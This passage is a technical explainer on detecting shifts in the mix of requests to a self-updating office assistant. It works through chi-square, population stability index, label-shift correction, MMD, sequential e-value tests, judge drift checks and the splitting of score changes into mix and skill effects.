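The simplest methods need only a type label for each recent request and a reference share for each type, such as its share of last year's log. Suppose that over 1,000 requests, the office assistant's share of meeting requests falls from 60 to 52 percent and its share of travel requests rises from 3 to 11 percent, while the other three types stay at 20, 12 and 5 percent.

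If pₖ is the old share of type k, qₖ the new one and n the number of recent requests, the chi-square statistic is

χ² = n × Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² / pₖ = 1,000 × (0.08² / 0.60 + 0.08² / 0.03) = 224

With five types there are 4 degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value above 9.5 only 5 percent of the time. The value here is far higher, so the change is almost certainly real. If the old shares came from a sample of 1,000 requests, they would be uncertain too, but a test comparing the two samples would give about 51, still far above 9.5.

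Chi-square grows with sample size, so it does not measure how large the change in requests is. *Critical issues with the Pearson's chi-square test* (2025) shows that multiplying every count by ten multiplies chi-square by ten, so any difference becomes significant in a large enough sample.

The population stability index removes the sample size:

PSI = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) × ln(qₖ / pₖ) = 0.011 + 0.104 = 0.12

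Banks use this index to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people they built a credit score for. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that such rules are hard to justify statistically, but also that p-values are of doubtful use in the large samples banks have. The table compares the two measures for the office assistant, whose skill at each task type is the same in every row.

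| Change in shares | Requests | Chi-square | PSI | Change in mean success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel 3 to 11%, meetings 60 to 52% | 1,000 | 224 | 0.12 | −4.0 points |
| Travel 3 to 4%, meetings 60 to 59% | 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.003 | −0.5 points |
| Travel 3 to 4%, meetings 60 to 59% | 10,000 | 35 | 0.003 | −0.5 points |
| Documents 12 to 24%, email 20 to 8% | 1,000 | 192 | 0.19 | 0.0 points |

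Neither measure contains information about success. In the top row, mean success falls from 83.8 to 79.8 percent although the index is only moderate. In the bottom row, the index is higher but the mean does not change, because the assistant succeeds at 80 percent of both document and email requests.

The index has problems with small samples too. Even when the mix of requests hasn't changed, chance makes the index average roughly (K − 1) / n for K types and n recent requests. That is 0.004 for five types and 1,000 requests, but about 0.15 for 30 types and 200 requests. If a type has no recent requests, the index can't be calculated. The tester can merge the rarest types for this test only, or wait for more requests.

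The index also depends on the reference period. If travel's share of requests grew by two thirds of a percentage point every month for a year, comparing each month with the one before would never give an index above 0.002, but comparing the final month with the original shares would give 0.12. Seasonal work needs to be compared with the same month of the previous year.

Both measures work only if the labels still mean what they used to. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on everybody. Every customer then has one more enquiry on file and looks riskier, though their behaviour hasn't changed. Similarly, a new version of the model that labels requests could make the requests appear to change when they haven't, so the tester should first run it on a few hundred saved requests whose labels are known.

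### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Even a classifier with constant error rates distorts the shares of request types. Suppose it labels 85 percent of travel requests correctly and mislabels 2 percent of other requests as travel. If travel's true share grows from 3 to 11 percent, its measured share grows from 4.5 to 11.1 percent, so a 3.7-fold increase looks like a 2.5-fold one.

Lipton and colleagues recover the true shares from the reported ones. The inputs are the classifier's reports on recent requests and its confusion matrix C, a table of how often it assigns each label to requests of each true type. People only have to label the older requests from which the tester builds C. The estimate is

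q = C⁻¹r

where r is the list of reported shares. With two groups, travel and everything else, this reduces to

travel's share = (reported share − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02)

and a reported share of 11.13 percent gives back the true 11 percent. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but it has to tell the types apart to some degree. With 1,000 requests, the standard error here is about 1.2 points. A classifier that recognised half of the travel requests and mistook 10 percent of the others for travel would give a standard error of about 2.8.

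The formula also fails if a new type of request appears, because it assumes that requests of a given type look the same as before. Suppose visa applications make up 5 percent of requests and the classifier labels 60 percent of them as travel. The formula would estimate travel at 6.5 percent of requests when its true share is still 3 percent. The formula is therefore suited to measuring a change in the mix of requests only after the tester has looked for new types.

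Other methods are available when the classifier is uncertain. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with one that uses the classifier's full probabilities and searches for the shares that best explain them. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) develops a Bayesian version.

### Tests on embeddings

Tests on embeddings don't need a list of request types, so they can detect a change caused by a new type, such as visa applications, before anyone has thought to list it.

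Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, takes the embeddings of a sample of old requests and a sample of new ones and compares three average similarities:

MMD² = (average similarity between two old requests) + (average between two new ones) − 2 × (average between an old and a new one)

The similarity between embeddings a and b is usually calculated as exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical requests and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the average similarity between samples equals the average within them, apart from noise. To estimate this noise, the tester shuffles the requests between the samples many times and recalculates the difference each time. The test produces a single p-value for the whole stream, which doesn't show what has changed.

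MMD can also be insensitive to changes in rare types. In a simplified case where requests of the same type are identical and requests of different types have no similarity, MMD² equals Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)². If travel disappeared and email gained its 3 points, MMD² would be 0.0018, the same as if 3 points had moved from meetings to email. Chi-square divides each squared difference by the old share, so it would be nearly six times as large if travel disappeared as it would be if meetings lost the 3 points.

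The other common method is to train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. The tester mixes equal numbers of both, trains on half of them and measures accuracy on the rest. Accuracy near 50 percent means the classifier found no difference. In the worked example, a classifier that relied on type alone could reach at most 54 percent, because only 8 percent of the requests have shifted between types. Reliably telling 54 percent from 50 takes about 960 requests in the half kept for measurement, whereas the chi-square test would usually detect the change with 100 recent requests.

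An advantage of the classifier is that the tester can read the 50 requests it most confidently labels as new. If half of them mention visas, the cause of the change is obvious. Both embedding methods react to any difference in text, so they may trigger an alarm when a department starts writing its requests in Polish or a new form adds a greeting, even though the assistant still has to do the same work.

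### Success on freshly graded requests

None of these methods can detect the fare ban. To detect it, someone has to take a random sample of recent requests from each type, decide what the correct response is today and grade what the assistant did. This gives a current success rate sₖ for each type. Weighting these rates by the current shares qₖ gives the mean Σₖ qₖsₖ.

This is the only method here that can detect all three changes, if graders are allowed to mark a request as belonging to no known type. But it takes a lot of labour. If each request takes ten minutes to grade, grading 100 requests of each of the five types takes more than two working weeks. The frozen control should attempt the same fresh requests, so that luck in the sample does not affect the comparison between versions.

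A language model can grade many more requests than people can. One way to combine the two is to let the model grade everything and use a small human-graded sample to correct its bias:

estimate = model's average on all requests + average of (human grade − model grade) on the sample

Suppose a grading model passes the agent on 50 percent of 200 travel requests. A person also grades 40 of these and passes 17, while the model passes 21 of the same 40. The person's pass rate is 10 points lower, so the corrected estimate for all 200 is 40 percent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to language models that answer questions. Its method raised alarms sooner than monitoring without model-made labels, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates.

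### How the methods compared on images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the source for much of this work. The study changed two collections of small images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5 percent significance level. The table shows detection rates averaged over all the changes.

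| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate tests on each of a classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-square on the classifier's chosen labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed images (best version) | 43% | 61% | – |

Testing the probabilities worked best overall, even for changes that broke the assumption behind it. When an image classifier becomes less certain, its probabilities give an early warning that its chosen labels do not. A tester who already runs a type classifier should therefore store its probabilities as well as its labels. MMD has no figure for 10,000 images because there were too many pairs to compare.

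Rare changes were hard for every method to detect. The best method detected the removal of part of one class, which is closest to a change in the mix of requests, in only 7 percent of tests with 100 images and 40 percent with 1,000. When a change affected 10 percent of images, the same method detected it in 25 percent of tests with 100 images.

These rates do not apply to an office assistant. Most of the changes altered the pictures rather than the class proportions, which puts a test on class labels at a disadvantage. The averages also depend on which changes the researchers chose, and each result comes from five random splits of the data. Rabanser and colleagues list text and continuous streams as open questions.

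### Tests on language-model traffic

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used English prompts from WildChat to measure how much real requests differ. Their main measure, MAUVE, compares two sets of texts in embedding space and gives a score near 1 if they are alike. They also trained small models on one set of prompts and had them answer prompts from another set. GPT-4o judged these answers against those of a model trained on data matching the second set.

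| Prompts that differ by | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (random halves) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompts changed a great deal within about a year, but the size of a difference predicted its harm poorly. Prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between time periods, yet the mismatched model lost twice as often in the user-group comparisons. This may be partly because the matched model in the time comparisons had also trained on the earlier months, which made the two models more alike. Losses this lopsided are surprising in any case, and only one judge evaluated them.

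Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, report on a system much closer to the office assistant. At Microsoft, a language model labels requests to create or edit documents on 21 characteristics, such as intent, output type and tone. Only the labels leave the protected environment. For each characteristic, the system measures the Jensen–Shannon distance d between the shares in live traffic and those in a test set. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and the office assistant's change of mix would give 0.14. The system then converts it to a score:

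alignment = 1 − d / (average d after shuffling the test set's shares among the categories)

with any negative result set to 0. A score of 1 means identical shares, and 0 means no better than a random shuffle.

A test set for creating Excel files, built by hand over the years, scored 0.28 when compared with a week of traffic in April 2026. A synthetic set that followed the traffic scored 0.92. A model graded the agent's accuracy from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the scores. That is plausible, but the two sets differ in who wrote the tasks as well as in the mix of tasks, so the gap does not measure drift alone.

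Poor alignment between a test set and the traffic is also not always a fault. Microsoft's old set was meant to cover the product's functions, and a balanced test for collapse differs from the traffic on purpose. To detect a change in requests, the office assistant's owner should compare new traffic with old traffic, and use the traffic shares only as weights.

The labelling in that study was less reliable for rare emotions. When a model wrote requests from given labels and another pass labelled them again, common emotions usually kept their labels, but rare ones such as curiosity tended to become "neutral". If the same happened with task types, a rare type could grow unnoticed because its requests would be counted under a common one.

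Other recent systems look at requests in batches. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for attempts to copy a model by sending it many questions. Each question is plausible by itself, so the paper uses MMD and other tests to compare whole windows of traffic with normal use. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which monitors decisions by language models, applies a chi-square test to the predicted labels in windows of 50 items. It also measures how far each input lies from its nearest neighbours in a reference pool, which is useful for detecting new types of request.

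### Splitting a fall in the score

When the average falls, the owner needs to know how much of the fall comes from the mix and how much from the assistant. Let sₖ be the old success rate on type k and s′ₖ the new one. The change in the traffic-weighted mean is then exactly

Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) × (sₖ + s′ₖ) / 2 + Σₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ) × (pₖ + qₖ) / 2

The left sum is the effect of the change in the mix of requests, and the right sum is the effect of the change in skill. If skill has not changed, the right sum is zero, and the change in mix caused the whole 4-point fall in the worked example.

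Suppose that travel requests increased during the same quarter that updates raised the agent's success rate on meetings to 96 percent and lowered it on travel to 27 percent.

| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frozen control | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Updating copy | 87.6% | 82.1% |

The owner sees the average fall from 83.8 to 82.1 percent. Under the formula, the change in mix lowered the average by 4.76 points and the change in skill raised it by 3.02. The mix effect depends on which copy is measured, since the new mix lowers the frozen control's average by 4.0 points and the updating copy's by 5.5. The skill effect likewise depends on which mix is used, and the formula takes the midpoint for both. The mix effect is larger for the updating copy because travel requests became more common just as the assistant got worse at them.

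The total effect of skill can be positive even when the agent has become worse at some types of task. Of the 3.02 points here, meetings contribute +3.36 and travel −0.91, so the owner should keep the terms for each task type separate.

The split is also only as good as the list of types. If connecting flights rose from half to three quarters of travel requests, and the assistant succeeded on 70 percent of direct flights and 10 percent of connections, its success on travel would fall from 40 to 25 percent. The formula would count this as lost skill, although it is a change of mix inside one type. Running both versions of the assistant on old and fresh tasks helps to separate the causes:

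| What the tester observes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The live assistant does worse on the old held-out tasks, but the frozen control does not | An update |
| Both do worse on the old tasks | A changed tool, language model or grader |
| Both do as well as before on the old tasks but worse on fresh requests of the same type | Harder requests, or a new correct response |
| Both do as well as before on every type, but the average falls | A change of mix |

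### Harmful and harmless changes

Traffic changes constantly, and most changes need no response. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore changes that do not substantially reduce performance. The paper therefore tests whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount, rather than whether the inputs look different.

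That requires graded requests. To save labour, Rabanser and colleagues grade only the examples that a classifier rates most likely to be new. If the model does well on those, the change is probably harmless. In one of their tests, the new images showed objects from angles missing from the training images. The detectors found the change easily, but the model's accuracy did not fall. Because the graded requests are the most unusual ones and not a random sample, accuracy on them does not estimate accuracy on travel requests as a whole.

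To test for collapse, the tester has to apply the harm test to each task type separately, because an average can hide a fall in one of them. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, with a strong judge grading 10, 20 or 30 percent of the items. At all three rates, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, but separate monitors for each topic did.

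The office assistant's shift towards travel requests leaves users worse off, since four more requests in every hundred fail. But the assistant has lost no skill, so undoing its latest updates would not help.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

False alarms add up over repeated tests just as they do over many task types. An owner who tests every week at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weekly results are independent. Testing more often raises that chance. Li repeated a standard test after every new observation on streams in which nothing changed, and it raised an alarm in 75 percent of them. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that a p-value is valid only if the tester fixes the sample size in advance, which someone who keeps looking until a result is significant has not done.

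*SHIFT-JEV* limits false alarms by setting its alarm levels so that at most 5 percent of simulated streams without a change trigger an alarm. This works if real traffic resembles the simulation and monitoring lasts no longer than the simulated streams.

An older method called CUSUM keeps a running sum:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ)

To detect a rise in travel requests from 3 to 11 percent, the tester sets zₜ to ln(0.11 / 0.03) = +1.30 for a travel request and to ln(0.89 / 0.97) = −0.09 for any other. While travel requests stay at 3 percent, the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 11 percent, it climbs by an average of 0.066 per request. With an alarm threshold of 10.82, false alarms are on average at least 50,000 requests apart, or about a year at 200 requests per working day. After the change, the sum would typically reach the threshold within a day.

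CUSUM still produces false alarms eventually, but a betting test like the one in PACE limits the chance of ever having one. To monitor travel, the tester multiplies the running total by 0.675 after each success and by 1.217 after each failure, and raises an alarm at 20. As long as the assistant still succeeds on at least 40 percent of travel requests, these multipliers, called e-values, average at most 1, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent.

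These multipliers work best if success has fallen to 27 percent, and detecting that fall takes about 80 graded travel requests. Detecting a fall to 15 percent, with multipliers chosen for that fall, takes about 20. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same general pattern, in which larger changes take less time to detect. Since nobody knows the size of a fall in advance, practical versions adjust the multipliers as graded requests come in and take somewhat longer to detect a fall.

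Monitoring all five types at once requires a threshold of 100 for each, which raises the number of requests needed from 80 to about 125. Good results also shrink the total, typically to about 0.02 after 100 graded requests at the normal success rate, so a later fall would take more than twice as long to detect. Restarting the test every quarter avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

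*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes methods that remain valid when testers choose subgroups and samples based on earlier results. A tester who noticed failures on Polish invoices could therefore concentrate the next samples there.

### When the judge or the model has changed

A language model used as a judge to grade requests can itself change when its provider updates it. Li's remedy is to keep a fixed set of human-graded items, called anchors, and have the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. The agent and its users cannot affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human grades suggests that the judge has changed.

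One e-value test monitors the product and another monitors the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test, or within a set number of items after it, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five items, the rule detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each.

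A stricter judge causes more trouble than a lenient one, because it makes a healthy product look worse. When Li told the judge to grade more strictly and waited up to 50 items for the anchors, the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers. Waiting up to 300 items reduced this to 10 runs, but a real decline in the product then takes longer to confirm. The method also assumes that the human grades remain correct, so a new company policy would require new anchors.

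The language model inside the agent can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its answer over time. It found dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of commercial services. Such a change would affect both the live version of the office assistant and the frozen control.

### How an agent changes its own traffic

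Poor service from the agent can also drive requests away, as in the model by Hashimoto and colleagues. This raises the average score, so an owner who watches only that score would think the agent was improving. Suppose updates have lowered success on travel requests to 27 percent. The traffic-weighted mean then rises from 87.6 to 88.5 percent if half of the travel requests disappear, and to 89.5 percent if all of them do.

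A fall in a task type's share of requests therefore deserves as much attention as a rise. The owner can compare the assistant's log with an independent record of need, such as the number of trips the travel desk handled. If staff travel as much as before but ask the assistant half as often, they have probably given up on it. The owner can also check whether people return less often after a failed travel request than after a successful one. This comparison is imperfect because requests about complicated trips fail more often, and people planning such trips may have other reasons to call the travel desk.

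A change in the requests can also hide an improvement. If the assistant improved from 40 to 60 percent on travel and users heard about it, travel might grow from 3 to 11 percent of requests. Mean success would then fall from 83.8 to 82.0 percent, even though the assistant did no worse on any other type of task.

Users also change how they ask. Seegmiller and Preum read WildChat prompts and found that later ones tended to be longer and to contain more explicit instructions, which they suggest may reflect users' growing familiarity with the models. They also found that heavy users often repeated a template. The researchers read only 30 pairs of prompts for each comparison, and the data cannot show whether the model's behaviour caused the change. A self-improving agent learns from the requests that remain, so its stored skills narrow along with them.

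To keep some evidence on tasks that employees no longer send the assistant, the owner can ask a few employees each month to send it tasks they would normally do another way. These requests should not count toward the traffic shares, since the owner arranged them.

### What to do after an alarm

The tester should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, by rerunning the type classifier on saved requests, the judge on its anchors, and the frozen control on some old tasks. If all three give their usual results, the requests themselves have probably changed.

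The tester then draws a fresh sample. Travel requests make up 11 percent of the 200 requests that arrive each day, so collecting 100 of them takes about five working days. For a rarer type, the tester again has to search the log. Each sample should also include requests from the types that appear stable, in case the alarm identified the wrong type.

People who know the current rules label the requests and state the correct response to each. If they find a group of similar requests that needs its own tools or skills, the tester adds a type to the list and builds tasks for it. When the correct response has changed, the tester corrects the answer keys in every set and rescores the saved results, just as after fixing a faulty grader.

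The labels can also help reveal a simple cause. Levit and colleagues investigated complaints about questions on Excel files and found that Microsoft's system left out formulas, filters and other details to save space. After engineers restored these details, the assistant gave satisfactory answers in three of five sampled failures involving formulas and two of five involving filters. The samples are tiny, but an owner can make this kind of repair without waiting for the agent to learn a workaround.

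Next, the tester runs the live assistant and the frozen control on the old core and the new tasks. Some earlier decisions may also need to change. For example, the update that gained 4 points on meetings but lost 25 points each on spreadsheets and travel raised the mean by 0.4 points under the old mix, but lowers it by 1.9 points under the new one. The tester can calculate this from the saved scores without rerunning any tests.

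Whether to pause updates depends on what has changed. If only the mix of known types has changed, the loop can continue once the owner has adjusted the weights, provided the acceptance rule protects every type. If the correct response has changed, the owner should stop the loop at once. With the old answers still in the validation set, the loop would reject an update that follows the fare ban and might accept one that breaks it. A pause is also sensible when a new type makes up a large share of requests and has no test tasks yet, because updates might make the agent worse at it without anyone noticing.

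If the assistant pauses its updates when the requests change, it can't learn the new work. A compromise is to allow only updates that preserve what worked before. In the customer service experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent that had to preserve its workflow's main behaviour solved 33.4 percent of the new complex tasks, compared with 23.9 percent for the unrestricted agent. However, their analysis suggests that such a restriction will usually involve a trade-off, because a stronger penalty for changing old behaviour also makes each step towards the new tasks smaller.

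In current systems, the agent rarely makes these decisions itself. In *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025), Liu and van der Schaar argue that improvement loops with fixed, human-designed rules may work in one domain and fail in another, so people must intervene whenever the tasks shift. They would like agents to take over more of this planning. Until that works reliably, the owner should name a person who can stop the loop and decide when it restarts.

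The loop can restart when the new tasks have passed their checks and the assistant has a baseline score on each affected type. The tester then saves the current shares as a new reference and keeps the original, so that the next gradual change will show up against both.
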